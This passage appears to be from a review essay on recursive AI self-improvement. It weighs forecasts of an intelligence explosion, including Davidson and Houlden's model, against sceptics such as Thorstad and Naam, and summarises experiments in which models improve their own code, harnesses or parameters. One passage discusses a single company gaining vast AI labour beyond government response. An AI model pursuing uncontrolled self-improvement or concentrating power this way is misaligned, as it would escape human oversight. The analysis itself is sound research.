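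When C is fixed, the three equations reduce to the growth equation, with a growth exponent of 1 + λα − β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. The returns to research, r, are λα/β, so doublings get faster when r is above 1 and slower when it is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden's central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. These give an r of 1.2 and a growth exponent of 1.05, so at first each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. With an r of 2.5 and the same λ and α, each doubling would take about 12 percent less.

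To include a limit, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at a ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings. Progress then slows for the remaining five-sixths. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reserves the term "software intelligence explosion" for acceleration that sustains itself in the long run, rather than a temporary rise in the growth rate. The rise is temporary in every run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, so none meets that definition, however large the rise.

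### Where the numbers come from

The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden collected several rough estimates of the initial speed-up. Researchers they surveyed gave answers that implied speed-ups of 10, 21 or 28 times, depending on the question. In a simple economic calculation, 900 times as much thinking produced 15 times as much progress. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplied progress by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they get in one another's way, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplied it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose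 a median of 8, lower than any of these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

The estimate of r starts from data on image-recognition software, whose training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raised this to about 4 to account for gains in capability and for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to 1.2 because computing power would no longer grow and the remaining ideas would be harder to find. Each adjustment moves the estimate by more than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate at all. Their range implies about a 60 percent chance that it would. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a more recent review, expresses somewhat more confidence that diminishing returns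 would not prevent an explosion. It also notes the limited data and simplified models, and finds the evidence on computing power mixed.

The returns to parallel labour determine how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. At the median of 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers overnight would raise the pace of progress by about 23 percent. The median reflects both duplicated effort and an assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress and experiments for the other half. The form of the equations also implies that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments, so the fixed stock of computers slows research but never stops it.

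The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10^28 calculations, against roughly 10^24 for a person's lifetime of learning. That suggests AI could improve 10,000-fold before it learns as efficiently as people do, and they allowed for anything from 100-fold to a million-fold. They suggested that AI could then learn more efficiently than people because it could see far more data, nearly all of it relevant and well chosen, and its learning method would not have to work within the physical constraints of a brain. Multiplying their guesses for these gains gave a further factor of 10^4 to 10^14, but they cut the top of the range to 10^10 because some of the gains might overlap.

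The total is a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress. They acknowledge that the gains would be much larger than any seen so far. The best historical example they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2, an early language model.

### The results

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
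|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden trust at most one significant figure, so they report the one-year results as about 60 and 20 percent. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been and might be more than 10 times as fast. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast unless someone finds a radically different approach to AI.

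The "years" in the table include progress from both computing power and software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. An initial speed-up of 6 would achieve that in one year without any further acceleration. Their range for the initial speed-up gives about a 60 percent chance that it exceeds 6, and about a 17 percent chance that it exceeds 20, the speed-up needed for ten years of AI progress in one year. These probabilities nearly match the simulated results, so the guess about the initial speed-up could by itself account for the one-year figures.

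Feedback makes more difference over shorter periods. To fit three years of progress into four months, software must improve 18 times as fast as before. The initial speed-up alone would be that large only about 21 percent of the time, but the simulation, which includes feedback, fits the progress into four months 41 percent of the time. Feedback in this model mostly concentrates progress into a short burst.

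Davidson and Houlden test the result with two variations. In the first, the company has to train new AI systems from scratch and must spend some of its software gains on making the training faster. This requirement hardly changes the probabilities. In the second, the speed-up builds gradually over five years as AI takes over more of the research. The chance of three years of progress in one stays near 60 percent, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 18 to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher returns and greater distance to the limits that they assumed in that version.

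They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and give reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It does not represent how AI systems would improve software, and it assumes that capability will keep rising with effective compute as it has in the past. Progress could stop soon after full automation if current methods stopped producing gains, or go much further if AI found a new approach. Holding computing power constant makes the forecast conservative, while leaving out human delays makes it more aggressive.

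### Why a limited episode would still matter

The levelling off is not very reassuring if it happens far above human ability. The first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, came about three years after that. Davidson and Houlden point out that this kind of acceleration would start from AI that already matched human experts in AI research, so another gain of similar size would produce systems well beyond human experts in many fields.

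A rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt illustrates six years of progress. A company might begin with 30,000 AIs that do research at the level of top human experts and think 30 times as fast as people. It could end with 30 million that are far more capable than any human expert and think 120 times as fast as people.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a simpler calculation. The number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year, so three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million. This counts only software progress, which is about half of what Davidson and Houlden mean by AI progress. The article, from a career-advice organisation, stresses who would control these workers. One company could have 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of the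 world's scientists while daily life elsewhere had hardly changed. Governments would have months to respond to a change they might have expected to take years.

The wider acceleration might continue after rapid software progress ends. The new AI workers could design better chips, and with robots they could build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues think these slower kinds of feedback are more likely than software feedback to keep progress accelerating. Leaving aside human constraints such as regulation, they put the chance at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip design alone and 80 percent for chip production alone. 80,000 Hours expects these hardware and robot loops to take 5 to 20 years to transform the economy.

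## The case against a runaway

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, also expected fast growth and forecast an economy that doubles every month or faster. But he disputed Yudkowsky's claim that a single machine could get far ahead of everybody else. Later sceptics have gone further and argued that AI research will get harder more quickly than AI can speed it up.

### Many small innovations

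Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, and then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes this claim, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson based his case on how innovation has worked so far. Most growth comes from a very large number of small improvements by many people and firms, and the improvements spread. Even the computer took decades to change the economy, and most of the benefit went to people other than its inventors. To outgrow the world, one project would have to find more improvements than everybody else combined, or keep the benefits of its discoveries to itself.

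Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools, until it overtakes the world economy. A sensible investor would ask why UberTool's inventions helped one another so much more than other companies' inventions do. Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s, actually planned to use each new computer tool to build the next. His group produced a remarkable series of inventions, but its lead did not keep growing, and other companies turned the ideas into products.

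Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was barely recursive. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but does little to help anyone invent a better mouse, and the inventors' brains stayed the same. This is a fair answer about Engelbart, who had no machine that could do research, but it doesn't explain why one company would pull away from rivals that own similar machines.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly knowledge, a huge store of particular facts and methods that takes a long time to gather and that AI projects could trade with one another. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how minds work. Language models partly support both views. They depend on an enormous amount of human-written text, as Hanson would expect, but they learn from all of it through a single general method. Hanson also pictured many small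 contributors, and the industry has become more concentrated than that. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating as an oligopoly, though none has left the others behind.

Spreading the research over several companies does not stop the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even if no single organisation could do so alone. Suppose there are four companies, and each improvement leads to 0.5 further improvements at the same company and 0.2 at each of the other three. The effect dies away within any one company, but it grows across the industry because each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total. Hanson's argument therefore makes it less likely that one machine will gain a decisive lead, but it does not rule out a large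 acceleration across the industry or singular growth.

### Growing effort, steady results

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always skill at certain kinds of problem in certain surroundings, not a quantity that a machine can simply have more of. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and a child who grows up without human company never acquires most of what people call intelligence. On this view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little, and a machine that rewrote itself would soon be limited by its environment.

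Yudkowsky answered that a good environment is not enough either. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn to talk. Human brains evolved on the savannah but could still get people to the Moon. Chollet's point is also much weaker for an AI system inside a large company than for an isolated machine, because the company's system already has the libraries, programming tools and computers that human researchers use.

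Chollet's argument from the history of science is harder to answer. Science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to instruments, computers and methods that help people make more discoveries. If such feedback were enough to cause an explosion, scientific progress should have exploded by now. Chollet saw roughly steady progress, even though the number of researchers had been doubling every 15 to 20 years and their computers had become vastly faster. He thought this was because problems were getting harder, and training researchers and coordinating their work took more and more effort.

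*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even if each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work people and machines can do grows faster. If each improvement takes 10 percent more work than the last and also enlarges the workforce by 10 percent, improvements arrive at a steady rate. If each enlarges the workforce by 20 percent instead, each takes about 8 percent less time than the last. Science has never had a workforce that grew this way, because discoveries do not produce scientists and a new scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train. But a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run it. So although the history of science is good evidence that problems get harder, it is poor evidence about whether AI labour could grow fast enough to compensate.

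Mathematics, one of Chollet's examples of steady progress, has since changed abruptly. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who noted that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and have now solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to go the same way, because there, too, computers can check answers and AI can practise thousands of times. He also criticises current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that they are less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities.

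Much of AI research may be less like a mathematics problem than Patel hopes. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents designed and ran their own studies to answer the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but struggled to choose hypotheses and to decide what evidence would settle a question, and they carried on with approaches that had plainly failed.

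The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes an argument close to Chollet's. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures, which he calls the production-progress paradox. AI could make this worse if everybody uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He sees a precedent in software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. He predicts that people will remain essential for work that falls between tasks and is hard to specify, so even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would cause no discontinuity.

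Narayanan's objection is one of the most far-reaching because, if he is right, there will be neither a runaway nor a large bounded acceleration. His objection depends on AI never learning to do the work between tasks. He reports that agents are still weak at creativity and judgement, but allows that they might overcome these limits soon.

### Thorstad on the growth assumption

Many critics of the singularity doubt that machines will ever reach human-level intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that they may, and questions only what happens next. He finds that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all make much the same assumption, that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond the human level. Chalmers models this growth as exponential, while Bostrom models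 it as singular. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Thorstad mainly objects that nobody has shown that such growth would last. He compares it with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that a claim as unusual as sustained explosive growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that people should give it a low probability until somebody supplies that evidence.

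Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, not the people working on them, so handing the research over to AI would not remove it.

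However, chips kept improving exponentially during those years because companies increased their research effort enough to offset its falling productivity. A self-improving AI could supply the extra effort. Whether it would supply enough depends on whether the returns to research are above 1, which we can't determine from falling productivity alone.

With returns below 1, progress could also speed up greatly for a while without a runaway. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to double every eight months, automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast, and the growth exponent is 0.5, so each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. The first doubling takes 0.8 months, and the first six take 13.5 months in total, nearly three years less than the four years they would have taken at the old pace. The eighth takes nine months, so by then progress is slower than it was before automation.

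Bottlenecks lead to a similar result. Thorstad's example is an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can go faster and the rest cannot. However much the nine-tenths improve, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same idea to AI companies, where the last 5 percent of the work might be taste, creativity or bureaucracy. The general rule is that the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work that cannot go faster:

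| Share of the work that stays at the old speed | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

A fixed bottleneck of any size rules out a singularity, but it rules out a large acceleration only if it takes up a large share of the work, as experiments on scarce computers might. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts both points. It doubts a sudden takeoff but expects a period of very high economic growth.

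Thorstad also mentions physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, so they cannot keep shrinking. Such limits rule out infinite growth, but they don't show how far today's AI is from reaching them.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If this pattern holds generally, even exponential growth in intelligence would require resources to grow faster than exponentially.

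The problem with this argument is its choice of units. Elo points measure chess players' strength, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one for the stronger player. A rating that climbs in a straight line therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether it grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale. Self-improvement depends on how much more research a better system can do, which neither Elo points nor transistor counts measure. Chalmers's argument has the same problem, since its premise about a 10 percent gain in intelligence also needs a unit.

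Thorstad is most convincing when he answers the arguments for a runaway. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with a single observation, that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high later. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to become easier to improve are not much stronger. Simplifying a simulated brain so that it runs faster, or training an AI on a larger library, would bring a real gain, but that gain probably would not keep repeating.

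These criticisms defeat Good's "unquestionably" and Chalmers's "always". They are much weaker against forecasts such as Davidson and Houlden's, which assume diminishing returns and a ceiling on progress. Thorstad also accepts that new abilities could in theory emerge in a few sharp leaps that lead to superintelligence, but says that nobody has given an argument for assigning this a substantial probability.

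### Naam's calculation

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

He draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which feedback sustains itself if a more capable AI adds enough research effort to produce the next gain in capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent to sustain the feedback. This threshold depends on how quickly research improves algorithms and how much those improvements raise the score, and at least rough data exist on both.

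The most uncertain input is how much research effort each point adds. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025. The shortfall is then a factor of about 1.7, much smaller than Naam's, but the researchers thought the engineers had very probably overestimated the benefit. With the other inputs unchanged, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent. Naam cites OpenAI's data as evidence that the loop is weak.

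| Shortfall | Research effort added per point | Total effect of 16 points on research effort | Growth compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 9% | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| 5 times | 3% | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 1.5% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

The last column follows from the sum for Turing's atomic pile, 1/(1 − k), where k is the strength of the feedback as a fraction of the strength needed to sustain itself. Feedback below that threshold still amplifies the growth that comes from hiring researchers and buying computers. If it were 1.7 times too weak to sustain itself, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without it. With Naam's figures, they would improve only 10 to 25 percent faster. If the feedback stayed that weak, there would be no large acceleration, bounded or not.

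The effect may well grow stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of the model's creators call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam himself warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

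He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, likewise find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. Spending that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, so companies cannot keep this up for long. That is a good reason to expect progress based on ever larger computers to slow down, but a weaker argument against a burst of software progress on computers a company already owns.

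Naam's other main argument is that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a person would need. For the same models, estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced AI at the start of September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes on OpenAI's figures and 9 minutes on Google's.

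A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If AI were improving as quickly on real research as on benchmarks, the gap would only delay the effects of automation. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. A widening gap would be a serious problem for forecasts of an imminent runaway, but the evidence is a few months of data from one company. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR found in November that AI was already speeding up the company's progress. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its published report, so outsiders cannot check it.

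## Whether the loop needs a new ability before it can start

Naam thinks the feedback already exists but is several times too weak. Others think AI still lacks something the loop needs, and that the loop will start once AI acquires it. Yudkowsky's seed AI, for example, had to understand its own design before it could improve that design. People who expect such a precondition have three different things in mind, and each would look different to an outside observer.

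| What has to come first | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| A minimum skill, such as recognising one's own mistakes | A self-improvement method fails with weaker models and begins to work with stronger ones |
| Full automation of AI research | Modest speed-ups while people still do part of the work, then a steep rise as AI takes over the last tasks |
| Loop strength above 1, whatever the cause | Perhaps nothing at first, and later a series of AI systems that each produce the next improvement more easily than the last |

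Researchers can test for a minimum skill directly, by giving the same method to a weak model and a strong one.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, the "improver", that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each improver by the quality of its solutions to a practice problem, which was to work out a hidden rule about strings of ten binary digits from examples, some of which were wrong.

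With GPT-4, the average score on fresh problems rose over the first few rounds. One of the improved improvers also did better than the original on five problems it had not been applied to before. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75 percent, compared with 21 percent for the original. The smallest gain was from 20.6 to 22.1 percent.

With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only three of the 25 runs gained 3 percent or more. The score also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. Some of its changes were harmless in a short solution but damaged the improver, which was longer.

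GPT-3.5 started ahead, scoring 65 percent on the practice problem with the original improver. GPT-4 scored 61 percent and tended to write elaborate programs that ran out of time. Anyone who used these scores to predict which model would be better at improving itself would have chosen the wrong one.

STOP is recursive in Liu and colleagues' sense because the improver itself changes, but the language model stays the same. *Dalek* (2026) casts some doubt on how much such loops add. It reports that methods that automatically rewrite the software around a model do not consistently beat the simpler approach of spending the same computing budget on more attempts at each problem.

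### Why judging has to be better than producing

STOP used a scoring program to identify the better versions. Many self-improvement methods have no external scorer, so the model has to score its own outputs.

Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly, marks all its answers, and then trains on the ones it approves. If it approves everything, 40 percent of the approved answers are right and the training has nothing to teach it. Suppose instead that it approves 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are right is then

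(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.32 / 0.56 ≈ 57 percent

Training on the answers the model approves can raise its accuracy towards 57 percent. If it approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, 40 percent of the approved answers will be right, however strict it is. If it approves wrong answers at a higher rate, training makes it worse. So for training to improve the model, the answers it approves must be right more often than the answers it gives.

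*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between the two figures, 17 points in this example, the generation-verification gap. The study measured it in several families of models by having each model write 128 answers to every question and mark each answer once. On mathematics questions, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models under nearly every way of marking, even though those models got a fair number of questions right.

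The contrast was sharpest on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The sizes below are numbers of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

| Qwen-2 model | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66% | −0.09 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | 16.99 points |

About 26 percent of the Sudoku solutions that the largest model approved were right, nearly three times its usual rate. The smaller models gained nothing from checking, although checking a finished grid is much easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data contained plenty of marked mathematics but very little marked Sudoku.

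On trivia questions, even the largest model had a gap below one point, though it got 41 percent of them right. A model that never learned a fact has little chance of recognising it among its own guesses. Models also tend to be worse at judging answers they can't fix by themselves, which is where they most need good judgement. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model picked the better of two answers 87.7 percent of the time when it could have fixed the faulty answer by itself, but only 72.2 percent of the time when it would have needed a user's comments to fix it.

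The Sudoku results look like good evidence for a minimum skill, but other results in the same study suggest a more gradual change. On mathematics, when answers were marked in a suitable way, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with the computing power used in training. If the gap rises steadily from below zero to above it, a self-improvement method would start to work at the crossing point without any break in the trend.

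The marking method also mattered. In one comparison, the 0.5-billion-parameter model gained less than one point when it explained its marks in words, but 3.4 points when the researchers ranked answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". This result seems inconsistent with the study's statement that small models cannot improve themselves.

Even models above the minimum did not keep improving. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers they rarely gave.

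### Self-marking in 2026

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner version of this test. The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, in which the solver must work out who is which. Each model marked its own answers several times, and the researchers kept only the marks it gave consistently. They then trained it to prefer the answers it had approved to the ones it had rejected. In another version, the model criticised its wrong answers and revised them. For comparison, they also trained each model with the true solutions. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

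| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own marks, best setting | Own criticism and revision | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained only 0.6 points, and even that figure is generous, because it came from the best of four settings and the other three made the model worse. With the true solutions, it reached 12.5 percent, so it could learn from good solutions but couldn't produce them. The largest model's revisions were almost as useful as the true solutions.

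Qi and colleagues conclude that there is a "capability threshold", and suggest that a model needs to solve roughly 30 percent of these puzzles before its own marks help. They tested only three model sizes, so the evidence fits a threshold anywhere between 8 and 31 percent. They also mention other studies in which models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters improved themselves, so no single size seems to be necessary. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), where models learned from their own comparisons of pairs of answers, the benefit grew with model size, with no obvious minimum. Judges preferred the trained model to the original 54.6 percent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 percent at 14 billion.

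As in the earlier work, repetition helped less and less. Three rounds of self-marking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0 to 40.7, 43.3 and then 44.1 percent. One more round, with true solutions, raised it to about 53 percent. Training hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, so the model mostly got better at choosing solutions it could already find.

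*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from results like these, that current designs are below an "introspection threshold" for recursive self-improvement. Its evidence is that self-improvement keeps levelling off and models are unreliable judges of their own work. But self-improvement levels off in strong models as well as weak ones, so the levelling off is poor evidence for a threshold that a better model would cross. A simpler explanation is that a model working alone runs out of information. In AI research, researchers and their AI systems can get more information by running experiments.

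### Habits and lucky successes

A model whose answers are checked from outside doesn't need good judgement, but it may still lack something else. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained both models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success.

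Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen got about 60 percent of the puzzles right and Llama about 30 percent. The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already had these habits before training, especially the first two, and Llama mostly did not. This mattered because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes.

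To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of examples, written by a stronger model, that showed the habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it was not just copying solutions. When the examples were meaningless text of the same length, it stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so longer responses alone do not explain the improvement. Further training on mathematical documents that already showed the habits also worked, while similar documents that mostly lacked them helped little.

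This is the clearest evidence that a particular skill can determine whether self-improvement works. But the researchers added that skill in a brief round of extra training, so it did not have to emerge from a larger model. A developer who understood what was missing could add it the same way.

A model also needs to succeed occasionally, or training has no successful attempts to reinforce. Gandhi and colleagues sampled four attempts at each problem. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of four attempts will succeed 34 percent of the time. At a 1 percent chance this falls to 4 percent, and at 0.1 percent to 0.4 percent. So a model that rarely succeeds can still learn, but very slowly.

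*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that pattern in a small set of exploratory runs. Qwen3.5-2B, which almost never solved most of the problems, gained nothing from 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen3.5-9B gained 48 points. Two models that started out stronger gained 18 and 11 points, since they had less left to learn. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded by chance often enough to learn from its successes, which would look like a new ability to learn to someone who compared only the two Qwen3.5 models.

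### Writing improvements and using them

Developers now get many gains by improving a model's "harness", the prompts, tools, stored notes and other software around it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), Lin, Wu and colleagues separated two skills a self-improving system needs: writing useful changes to the harness and working better because of them. They tested seven models on three sets of practical tasks, with one model writing the changes and another doing the tasks.

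The weak models in the STOP experiment failed at writing improvements, but Lin and colleagues found hardly any difference between strong and weak models at this task. The best and worst models were never more than 3.1 points apart on any set of tasks, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote improvements about as useful as those from Claude Opus 4.6. This is probably because most of the changes in Lin's study were written instructions, which are easier to get right than a program that has to improve other programs.

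The models differed far more in how much they gained. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, the larger Qwen3-235B gained 19.3, and Opus 4.6, which already solved 74 percent of the tasks, gained 2.6. On another set of tasks, Qwen3-32B opened the relevant instructions 25 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for Opus. When they opened the instructions, Qwen3-32B followed them 14 percent of the time and Opus 76 percent.

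So the missing skill here was following long instructions, which has no special connection with AI research. Comparing gains in points can also mislead, because a gain of 4.4 points more than doubled Qwen3-32B's starting score of 3.6 percent. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that another study found the largest gains in the weakest model.

Better instructions can lower the minimum ability a model needs to start the loop. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found that instructions that helped the most advanced models did nothing for weak ones or made them worse. When the researchers added a guide to how weak models go wrong, those models could revise their own instructions and keep the gains over several rounds. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of this work, concludes that models that already program well can usefully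 improve their own harnesses, but smaller models still need help from a stronger one.

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full loop in *RSI-Env*. They let Qwen3.8-27B change its own harness and parameters, and each new version took over the next round of work. Each run had up to ten rounds of three hours. When they asked it to improve its knowledge, its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 82 to 85 and then 88 percent, but its score on difficult science questions fell from 65 to 53 percent in the same run.

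The researchers also tested two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in Qwen's place as the improver. Neither was consistently better than Qwen. On the knowledge task, Sol raised the SimpleQA score to 86.6 percent and Astra left it at 82. This suggests that a modest model already has whatever minimum ability the task requires, and that more ability doesn't automatically help. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Qwen worked on the task for about 28 hours, Sol for little more than one, and Astra for about five.

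The experiments show that each method of self-improvement requires a different minimum ability. A model may need to recognise a correct answer, write working code, try again after a mistake or follow instructions, and developers can often supply an ability that is missing. The leading companies' models already do all of these things well enough for some kinds of self-improvement to work. Any necessary skill that the loop still lacks must be one that these experiments do not test, such as choosing which research questions are worth asking.

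### Full automation as the starting point

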